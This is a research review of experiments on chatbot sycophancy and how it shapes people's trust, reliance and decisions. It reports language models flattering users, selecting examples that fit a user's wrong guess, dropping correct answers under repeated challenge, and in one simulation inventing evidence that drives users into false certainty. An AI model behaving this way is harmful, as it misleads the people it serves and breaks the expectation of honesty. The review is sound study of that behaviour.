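The researchers had expected people to learn something without feedback, because earlier studies of advice had found that they could. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the dates of historical events and gave them an adviser's estimate and range. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450, or gives a range of 900 years, is obviously not an expert. Bad advice is harder to recognize when a question has only two possible answers, and a language model can make a bad answer sound plausible.

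People can also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. If a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes on two-choice questions are independent, then

probability of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62% of questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on 54% with one who is right 60% of the time. The better adviser agrees more often, so agreement is a rough guide to accuracy. It becomes a better guide if people give most weight to the questions they feel sure about and their confidence is justified.

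Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found signs that people can adjust their reliance on advice without learning the right answers. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, each with a woman's face and a recorded voice. The more accurate advisers had more influence even on participants who never learned the correct answers.

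This method could not have worked in the experiments on language models. If a is 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever the adviser's accuracy, and participants in those experiments got 49% of the questions right. Their confidence was also a poor guide, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. By design, every adviser also agreed with the participant on exactly two of the first four questions. Without the correct answers, participants could tell a perfect adviser from a very inaccurate one only by their arguments.

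Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prevented learning. Their results show that people couldn't judge a persuasive model by its arguments over four conversations. A nurse who often asks a chatbot about nursing might still learn a lot about its accuracy, because she would recognise many of its mistakes, but she would learn less about how far to trust it on tax questions.

Agreement can also be misleading. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung created one adviser that was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, and another that was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. Among people without feedback, trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed and not on how often it was right, while the adviser's influence on their answers depended on both. Their behaviour was thus more sensitive to accuracy than their self-reports,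 the opposite of what happened with the language models. The evidence is thin, since the group had only 23 people and the effect of accuracy on their answers was borderline (p = 0.05).

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, also found that people relied more on advice from a source that had agreed with them, in a larger experiment with software. They had 301 people predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, with help from one of three simulated models. On the first 20 cases, which people tended to feel sure about, each model was right 70% of the time, but one gave the popular answer in 40% of cases, another in 70% and the third in all of them. The three models then made identical predictions on ten harder cases. People switched more often to the prediction of the model that had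 always given the popular answer than to that of the model that had given it least. They also trusted it more and thought it more accurate, so their trust was consistent with their reliance, but both were misguided because the models were equally accurate.

In another experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases before the harder ones began. Reliance then depended mostly on that accuracy, and no longer on past agreement. This single figure was enough for people to adjust their reliance without learning the correct answer to each question.

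Feedback has a similar effect on whom people choose to consult. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let participants choose between an adviser who was usually right and one who usually agreed with them. Participants who had seen the correct answers overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser, while preferences varied widely among those who had not.

Users who never learn the correct answers may therefore take a sycophantic chatbot's agreement as a sign of accuracy. Flattery may also help a model that disagrees. Jones and colleagues analysed the conversations in which the model opposed the participant's first answer. The model's odds of persuading the participant were about 2.5 times as high when its opening message complimented their intelligence or reasoning. A difference of that size would raise a 50% chance of persuasion to about 71%. The researchers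 adjusted for the length and tone of the participant's opening message, but they did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who were already easier to persuade.

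## Whether sycophantic answers raise or lower trust

In several experiments, people trusted a chatbot more when it always agreed with them, as would be expected if they took agreement as a sign of accuracy. But the people who used Carro's flattering chatbot came to trust it less, and some ordinary users describe the same experience. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared sycophantic models with alternatives that varied widely, and their participants did not all notice the agreement or want the same thing from a chatbot.

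### Experiments in which agreement raised trust

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports three experiments about conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply, generated with GPT-4o, that either sided with them or blamed them. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

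Participants rated two kinds of trust from 0 to 7: performance trust, which includes being capable and dependable, and moral trust, which includes being truthful and considerate. In the live chats, the sycophantic model scored 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust, a little under half a point each. People also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A sympathetic reply might raise moral trust just by being considerate, but that doesn't explain why people also thought the model was more capable.

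Political discussions gave a similar result. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o in the first experiment and abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5 in the second, and the third added Claude and Gemini. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their views to chatbots that challenged them. They also thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones were highly biased. Few people would trust a political adviser they thought was biased, although perceived bias is not the same as distrust.

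The longest experiment lasted three weeks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. Each week they rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group's preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's.

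That is an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic model would lean further towards the chatbot about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the model made no difference. The rating also measures a preference, which can have causes other than trust. People may turn to a chatbot because the conversation is pleasant, even if they think a friend would give better advice.

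### Evidence that agreement can lower trust

Sun and her co-author Ting Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot either moved to the user's side or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the user or stayed neutral in tone. These are the average ratings of how authentic it seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Tone | Moved to the user's side | Presented both sides |
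|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem more genuine, unless it also praised them, in which case agreement made it seem less genuine. Of the roughly 56 people who got both agreement and praise, 26 wrote sceptical comments. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom people don't take seriously.

Sun and Wang conclude that agreement combined with praise lowers trust, but their evidence is indirect. It comes from a statistical model in which agreement affects trust through authenticity, and they do not compare the four groups' average trust. Other parts of their analysis point the opposite way. Agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which was associated with about 0.25 points more trust in the chatbot's competence. Praise made the chatbot seem more sociable, which was associated with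 another 0.16. The effect through authenticity differed between the two tones by only 0.16. These figures come from separate models and can't simply be added, but people may have trusted the flattering, agreeable chatbot as much as the others overall.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their experiments with imagined disputes, where half the replies had the warm, casual tone of a close friend. Their coefficients imply that siding with the user raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply was machine-like, and by almost nothing when it was friendly. The difference was barely significant, and tone did not significantly change the effect on performance trust. Still, two teams working on different topics found that warmth and agreement together raised trust less than their separate effects would suggest.

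Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied sycophancy outside the laboratory. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, they searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users said they can't trust feedback from a chatbot that accepts every correction, including mistaken ones. One user had built a project on the chatbot's encouragement and lost all motivation after learning how readily it praised people.

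Complaints about trust made up only about 1.3% of the discussion, by a rough count based on word lists. These posts show how some people lose trust after noticing sycophancy, but they can't show how it affects the average user, because people who never noticed it had no reason to write about it.

### What the sycophantic model is compared with

An experiment on political or personal topics needs a second model for comparison, and a sycophantic model will look better if the second one is unpleasant. Cheng and colleagues instructed their comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Reddit readers had agreed that the person was at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody knew who was at fault in the live chats, for which the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. The disapproving model must have blamed some people unfairly,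 which gave them good reason to distrust it.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They explain that a neutral model is hard to build because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. Without one, the higher ratings could mean that people trust a model more when it takes their side, or that they trust it less when it condemns them.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) shows how much the measured effect of agreement on trust depends on what it is compared with. About 80 people talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view. Average trust was 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot, 4.56 for the opposing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. If the researchers had tested only the reinforcing and opposing chatbots, they would have found that agreement raised trust. The difference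 between the reinforcing and balanced chatbots was too small to be significant in so few people, so a study of just those two would have found no clear effect.

The other experiments mostly fit this pattern:

| Study | Comparison model | Ratings of the sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Disapproving | Trust 8–9% higher |
| Rathje and colleagues | Challenging | Seen as much less biased |
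| *Opinionated Chatbots* | Opposing | Trust 0.61 points higher |
| *Opinionated Chatbots* | Balanced | Trust 0.32 points lower, not significant |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral | Slightly more preferred for advice |
| Naveed and Fain | Default model | No significant difference in trust |
| Sun and Wang | Balanced | Less authentic with praise, more authentic without |
| Carro | Standard ChatGPT | Trust fell, but rose for the comparison model |

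In the experiment by Naveed and Fain, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version that put accuracy first scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default version. The mildly and strongly sycophantic versions did no better than the default. Making the model more agreeable may have added little that users could notice, because the default was already agreeable. On test questions with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time, when 50% would be neutral.

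Disagreement therefore seems to lower people's trust in a model more readily than agreement raises it. The three-week experiment is a partial exception, since its sycophantic model had a small advantage even over a neutral one. However, Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral model by removing any validating language from its replies in a second step, so it may have seemed colder than the chatbots people were used to.

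### Whether people notice

People can usually identify a sycophantic chatbot when asked to judge it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' sycophancy ratings were 2.32 standard deviations higher for highly sycophantic chatbots than for less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But a questionnaire about flattery prompts people to think about it, and ordinary chatbot users get no such prompt.

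Bo and colleagues found that novices often did not recognise sycophancy in the chatbot they had just used. P10 blamed the sycophantic chatbot's failure to offer alternatives on not having asked open-ended questions, and P13 blamed a poor result on having asked uninformed ones. Yet both knew about sycophancy in general, and when the researchers later raised the subject, both participants described real chatbots that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing.

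People can easily mistake agreement for sound judgement. One person who got agreement in a neutral tone from Sun and Wang's chatbot noticed the agreement but attributed it to the quality of the arguments: "I think I was making good points". Cheng and colleagues found that participants in the experiments on quarrels called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who talked to the disapproving model.

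A single conversation gives users little chance to learn that a chatbot would have agreed with anything, because they have to see it agree with something else. The Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied tested for this by proposing business ideas they knew to be bad, posing as a different person, or rephrasing a question. Others compared the answers with those of another chatbot. Few participants in a short experiment would think to run such tests, especially when discussing their own quarrel.

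Over the 12 conversations in the three-week experiment, people continued to prefer the sycophantic model's advice and felt increasingly understood by it. If trust depended only on whether people notice sycophancy, it should fall as they have more conversations. The participants had time to test the model, but no particular reason to.

People who notice flattery are also not always put off by it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people rated a computer more highly after it flattered them, even when they knew the praise was insincere. Naveed and Fain's participants did not trust the most sycophantic model significantly less than the default. In separate tests of factual accuracy, that model ended up with the right answer only 9% of the time when users repeatedly challenged it, compared with 60% for the default. But the participants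 had only three or four exchanges per topic, and on matters of opinion they could not catch it abandoning a correct answer.

So blatant flattery makes a loss of trust more likely but does not guarantee it. None of these experiments varied whether people noticed the agreement while keeping the chatbot's replies the same. A researcher could do so by showing half the participants the same chatbot agreeing just as warmly with someone who holds the opposite view. If noticing the agreement lowers trust, those participants should give much lower trust ratings than the other half.

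### Whether people want an answer or support

Whether people trust a chatbot should also depend on what they want from it. Someone who wants a fact can reasonably lose trust in a chatbot that repeats their own guess, because the answer is useless to them. But someone who feels miserable after an argument may want the chatbot to take their side, and can reasonably trust it more when it does.

In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral model and then rated its support. The sycophantic model scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel valued, but no higher for practical advice or new perspectives. In the three-week experiment, feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the sycophantic model's advantage as a source of advice, but greater certainty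 did not account for it.

Noshin and colleagues found about as much positive sentiment towards sycophancy as negative on Reddit (10% and 9.5% of the discussion). Users who valued it included people dealing with trauma or isolation, some of whom compared it to a therapist's acceptance.

The kind of question also matters, because users can discover that the model was wrong only if the question has a correct answer. Even then, they may not recognise the correct answer. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, P23, a novice, had a mistaken theory about a program. The less sycophantic chatbot corrected it, but P23 still believed the theory and so rated that chatbot's reliability as low.

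Researchers can't yet separate the effect of the type of question from the effect of the person's goal. The experiments on factual questions gave people a task to get right, while most of those on personal matters invited them to talk about their lives. An experimenter could separate the two effects by having everyone discuss the same kind of conflict, with half randomly assigned to find out whether they were at fault and the other half to seek comfort.

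### Intentions and recorded behaviour

Cheng and colleagues found a 13% increase in people's stated willingness to use the sycophantic model again, but they did not record whether anyone did, so the result does not measure reliance. They also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. These messages provide evidence about what people decide after sycophantic advice, but not about how much they use the model.

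Two other studies had people choose between chatbots. Rathje and colleagues report that participants chose to interact with sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without labels, then pick the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic model was picked by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it mostly said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Picking a favourite after trying all three is better evidence than a rating of one model, but a person can enjoy talking to a chatbot and still ignore its advice.

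People showed no such preference in how long they kept using a model. In the three-week experiment, about 16% of those with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging models. A $10 bonus for finishing may have kept people going whatever they thought of their chatbot. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in the number of exchanges in the policy discussions. People averaged 3.3 exchanges per topic with the strongly sycophantic model and 3.6 with the model that put accuracy first, even though they found the accuracy-first model less satisfying.

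Naveed and Fain also recorded how 198 other people revised emails after getting feedback. People who got feedback from the accuracy-first model added 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic model. The accuracy-first group may have followed the model's advice more, or the model may have given them more criticism to address. Because the people who revised emails weren't the ones who rated their trust, we can't tell from these results whether anyone acted on feedback from a model they distrusted.

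Carro came closest to measuring whether people return to the same model. Fewer of her participants kept using and following the sycophantic chatbot than the standard one, but her sycophantic chatbot was far more blatant than the model in the quarrel experiments and helped only with trivia. Nobody has yet recorded whether people who get subtly sycophantic advice on a personal problem return to the model without being paid to.

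## Whether sycophantic answers change what people decide

People can like and trust a flattering chatbot without deciding anything differently. In the largest experiment on this question, an ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot on average moved people away from the direction they were already leaning, contrary to the usual fear that its support pushes them further that way. In a smaller experiment, an ordinary chatbot left nearly everyone with a wrong idea and made them more confident in it. The two chatbots differed in how much information they gave beyond what followed from people's own guesses.

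### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists often study. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on preferences or values, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

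Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They made about a third of the decisions without help and the rest after chatting for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Half of these chats used a standard prompt, and the other half added an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Each chat opened with a ready-made message that included the participant's leaning. Only 14% of people edited this message.

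The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. With the extra instruction, these figures rose to 59 points and 77%.

To see whether this affected decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. A chatbot that pushed people further the way they leaned would have widened this gap. The standard chatbot narrowed it by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

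One participant was leaning towards putting little into a fund that three strangers would share. The standard chatbot called the caution sensible, but also suggested contributing 40–50% and worked through the payoffs. The participant contributed $1.61 of a possible $3. Another participant with the same leaning got the more sycophantic version, which replied, "Your past experience is a valuable guide here." That participant contributed nothing. Two cases are weak evidence of an effect on decisions, but the first shows how a chatbot can validate a user and still give reasons to reconsider.

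The convergence occurred in more than one kind of decision. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was at least marginally significant in ten of them. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant change the other way.

The 0.22 figure is probably somewhat too high, because three of the tasks offered only two options. Someone who leans towards cooperating and would have cooperated can change only by not cooperating, so even random changes of mind look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices in those three tasks, the overall effect fell to about 0.13. With this measure, the gap narrowed by 0.18 in tasks with correct answers and by 0.13 in the others, but the difference was not significant.

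### Choices and confidence

In tasks without a correct answer, people can't check whether the chatbot misled them, and convergence doesn't show that their decisions improved. For example, giving a stranger 50 cents more after a chat isn't necessarily a better choice. The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from the seven tasks with correct answers, where people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after the standard chat.

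The experiment also recorded how sure people were. These are the changes compared with no chat, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Standard chat | More sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap between the groups' beliefs about which side was best | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, tasks with correct answers | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the decision, tasks with correct answers | +0.16 | +0.17 |
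| Certainty about the decision, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The more sycophantic chatbot made people's beliefs diverge, but not their choices. It also made people more confident in their decisions than the standard chatbot did in tasks where no answer could be proven wrong. Its benefit to accuracy is doubtful, because the estimate drops to 0.04 and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for differences between people and tasks.

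Looking only at people's choices would have missed these effects on confidence. People who became more confident in a leaning might be harder to talk out of it later, but the experiment ended too soon to test that.

### Expert forecasts, other models and demand

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these experts, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap, and only 10% expected it to narrow the gap by as much as it did, even on the lower estimate of 0.13. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

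To check whether the standard chatbot was unusually mild, the researchers sent the experiment's 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of these models gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but 73.5% were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the stronger version. Models released since 2024 showed no trend towards more sycophancy. The comparison covers only first replies about economic decisions, so a model that gives way after a user has argued with it for an hour could still look mild.

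Participants did not seem to want more sycophancy either. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last was only marginally significant. They fit the trust ratings, which gained little when an already agreeable model was made more agreeable.

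### How users could discount the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a simple mathematical model. The AI in the model has useful but imperfect information and shifts its answers towards each user's leaning. Users who know roughly how large the shift usually is can subtract it and use the information that remains.

Suppose Ann plans to invest $600 in the stock fund and Ben plans to invest $400. The AI's honest estimate of the best amount is $520, but it shifts its answer $50 toward each person's plan, telling Ann $570 and Ben $470. If both expect this shift, they work out that the honest estimate is $520. If they give that estimate the same weight as their own plans, Ann invests $560 and Ben $460. The gap between them falls from $200 to $100, just as it would have with an unbiased adviser.

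The advice works less well if the slant is larger than they expect:

| Actual slant | Expected slant | Ann hears | Ben hears | Ann invests | Ben invests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| $50 | $50 | $570 | $470 | $560 | $460 | $100 |
| $150 | $50 | $670 | $370 | $610 | $410 | $200 |
| $250 | $50 | $770 | $270 | $660 | $360 | $300 |
| $50 | $0 | $570 | $470 | $585 | $435 | $150 |

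In general, the gap changes by

w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

where w is the weight that users give to the corrected advice, here 0.5. Unexpected slant first cancels the benefit of the advice, and pushes people apart only when it exceeds half the original gap. The row with a slant of $150 resembles the result for the more sycophantic chatbot, which left the gap about where it was without advice.

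The model also implies that sycophancy makes advice less useful even to users who allow for it. If the slant varies unpredictably from one answer to the next, they can subtract only its average. They should then give the advice less weight, because they don't know how much slant remains.

Discounting a chatbot's slant in this way would make it reasonable for people to use a chatbot they call biased. But the experiment did not measure how much slant participants expected, and their convergence does not by itself show that they discounted any. In the last row of the table, Ann and Ben suspect no slant, and the advice still brings them closer together because the slant is small compared with their disagreement.

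Conlon and Schwardmann's best evidence for discounting comes from experienced users, who should know what to expect. The standard chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. But the frequent users also rated the chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling half the participants how slanted the chatbot usually is. If people discount for slant, those participants should follow its supporting arguments less.

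Other findings suggest that the information in the chats mattered. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. In tasks with correct answers, it also narrowed more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to the right one. Longer chats did not narrow it more, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation. These are correlations within the standard chats, and people who were already open to changing their minds may have prompted more opposing arguments.

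### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

Discounting a sycophantic answer for its slant works only if the answer also contains other information. Batista and Griffiths studied a case where the answer may not, because the chatbot selects evidence that fits what the user already thinks.

Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. She thinks the rule is 80% likely to be "even numbers going up by two" and 20% likely to be "any even numbers", which is the correct rule. She tells a chatbot her guess and asks for another example.

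An unbiased chatbot would draw its example from the sets that fit the true rule. If one in ten sets of even numbers went up by two, nine times out of ten the example would be something like 14-2-30, and she would drop the narrow rule at once. Averaged over all the examples she might see, her belief in that rule would fall from 80% to about 10%.

A sycophantic chatbot instead draws the example from whatever rule she proposes. If she proposes the narrow rule, she gets something like 8-10-12. She believes this is a fair sample, and it would be unlikely under the broad rule, so by Bayes' theorem her confidence in the narrow rule rises to nearly 98%. A second such example raises it above 99%. Her reasoning is sound given what she believes, but the chatbot chose the examples to fit her proposal, so they are not evidence for it.

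Batista and Griffiths prove that such examples do not change people's average belief. They assume that people propose each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it, so 80 of 100 people like her would propose the narrow rule and 20 the broad one. After one example, some are almost certain of the narrow rule and others have rejected it, but their average belief in it is still 80%. As the conversations continue, individuals become more certain without the group's average belief getting any closer to the truth.

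They then tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6, proposed a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They did this again after each of two further examples. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. In the classic version of this puzzle, people can test number sequences of their own, but here the chatbot supplied all the evidence. The groups differed in how it chose the examples:

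| Examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Left to the ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People with the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and ended up more confident than they began. Most people who saw random examples also failed, but they appropriately lost confidence in their wrong rules. The difference between the ordinary chatbot and examples that contradicted a person's rule was less certain (p = 0.043 on a one-sided test). Those examples may have helped less than random ones because they ruled out too little. A sequence such as 2-8-14 disproves "going up by two" but not "even numbers in increasing order".

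In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to validate people enthusiastically but not how to choose examples. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, slightly more than with the ordinary chatbot, so flattery itself does not explain the result. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it and so choose examples that fit the guess, in which case a polite, neutral chatbot could do the same harm.

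The confidence figures are less reliable because 16.1% of people in the group with random examples gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their rule. The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot, so it shows that the ordinary chatbot was worse than random examples, but not that it was worse than having no chatbot.

### Why the two experiments differ

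Both experiments used fairly ordinary OpenAI models that favoured the user's first idea. But in the economic decisions, the standard chatbot could also explain the payoffs or do the arithmetic, and 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning. Participants in the number puzzle saw only two new examples, and they had no sign that their guess was wrong if both examples fitted it.

Discounting the AI's answer would help in both cases, but it would help Ann more. She can subtract $50 and recover the AI's honest estimate. The woman with the number puzzle could suspect that the chatbot was matching her guess and ignore its examples, which would save her from false confidence but wouldn't tell her the rule.

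The experiments also made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compare an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, which measures the combined effect of the chatbot's information and its slant. They also compare the ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one, and find that the additional slant was harmful. Most earlier studies resemble this second comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, for example, people who got sycophantic advice about a quarrel were less willing to make amends than people whose chatbot had criticised them, but no group went without advice. These participants also reported intentions, whereas most of the economic decisions could affect somebody's pay.

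Harm to a few people can also be hard to see in an average. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly logical user. In each round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, and the user takes that evidence into account before stating the next opinion. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of something false.

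Users almost never became sure of something false with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent evidence, half of the users who did not suspect it became sure of something false, and the other half became just as sure of the truth. The outcome depended on chance, because the chatbot amplified whatever opinion the user happened to express first. Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped only partly, since it could still select facts that suited the user. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly.

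Chandra and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann both model rational users who know about sycophancy, but they reach different conclusions. One reason is that they measure different outcomes, and users can discount sycophantic answers correctly on average while a minority still go badly wrong. Repetition also matters, because in the simulation each reply shapes the user's opinion, which the next reply then supports. The chats about economic decisions averaged only nine messages, too few to show whether real users drift this way.

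### Novices with a sycophantic assistant

The debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues is closer to everyday work. Its 24 students had 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot to repair a faulty machine-learning program, after writing down their own theories about the faults. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly better than leaving the program unchanged.

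Participants asked both chatbots a similar number of questions based on a misconception, and relied on both about equally often. But they spent 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the other. Counting only how often people relied on the chatbots would have missed this difference.

One student, P5, asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a mistaken idea. The chatbot agreed with the idea and supplied irrelevant code. P5 took the agreement as a sign of being on the right track and spent several turns trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," P5 said afterwards.

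The program displayed its performance scores, so these students could have noticed that something was wrong. They thought they had improved the program less with the sycophantic chatbot, yet they rated the two chatbots about equally reliable. They could not tell from a poor result whether to blame the chatbot, the task or themselves. P9 said that people who know the field can easily spot wrong information, but "in this experience, I can't really tell".

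The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sycophancy in ordinary chatbots. For both chatbots, a second model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot could therefore correct mistakes that an ordinary one might miss, while the other had instructions to go along with them. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

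As in the economic decisions, experience with AI seemed to help. Sycophancy reduced the accuracy of students' beliefs about the program much less if they were already heavy users of language models. But heavy users were no better at noticing the sycophancy, so they can't have been protected by consciously recognising it in the experiment.

### When agreement blocks a correction

As in Carro's experiment, a person's final answer may not show whether agreement influenced them, but the effect becomes visible when a second adviser disagrees. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from more than one AI system. When a team's first answer was wrong and one system confirmed it, the team failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5% of the time. The systems were not necessarily sycophantic, but a sycophantic one would confirm wrong answers far more often. A user who asks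 two chatbots to be safe may therefore gain little if one of them simply agrees.

Naveed and Fain found smaller effects when people discussed public policy or revised emails. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of the policy discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions of the model. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first, compared with 3.6% for the default, although the overall test across the versions was borderline. In the email task, the quality of the final drafts, as graded by an AI, did not differ significantly between versions.

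Lower trust in the accuracy-first model therefore did not make people change their opinions less often. That isn't strong evidence that trust was irrelevant, because the count of changed opinions includes both people who became more extreme and people who were persuaded to moderate their views. Opinions became more extreme in 28% of discussions with the default model and 19% of those with the accuracy-first model.

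## Whether changing what people say changes what they do

Most of the experiments so far measured trust and reliance together. A more direct test is to change how much people say they trust a system and see whether their reliance changes too. If reliance depends on trust, a warning that lowers trust should also lower reliance.

The change in reliance may be too small to detect, however. Suppose trust affects reliance fairly strongly, so that one standard deviation more trust produces half a standard deviation more reliance. A warning that lowers trust by 0.18 standard deviations should then lower reliance by only 0.09. Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. With a smaller experiment, they could easily detect a change in attitudes but not in behaviour, even if attitudes do guide behaviour.

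### Warning banners on a sycophantic chatbot

Some recent US legislative proposals would put warning labels on chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested such labels on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). As in Cheng's earlier experiment on quarrels, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

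The researchers randomly assigned people to see no banner or one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The first said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second said that it was AI and warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third added that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect on any rating. These are the effects of the other two compared with no banner, in standard deviations:

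| Rating | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
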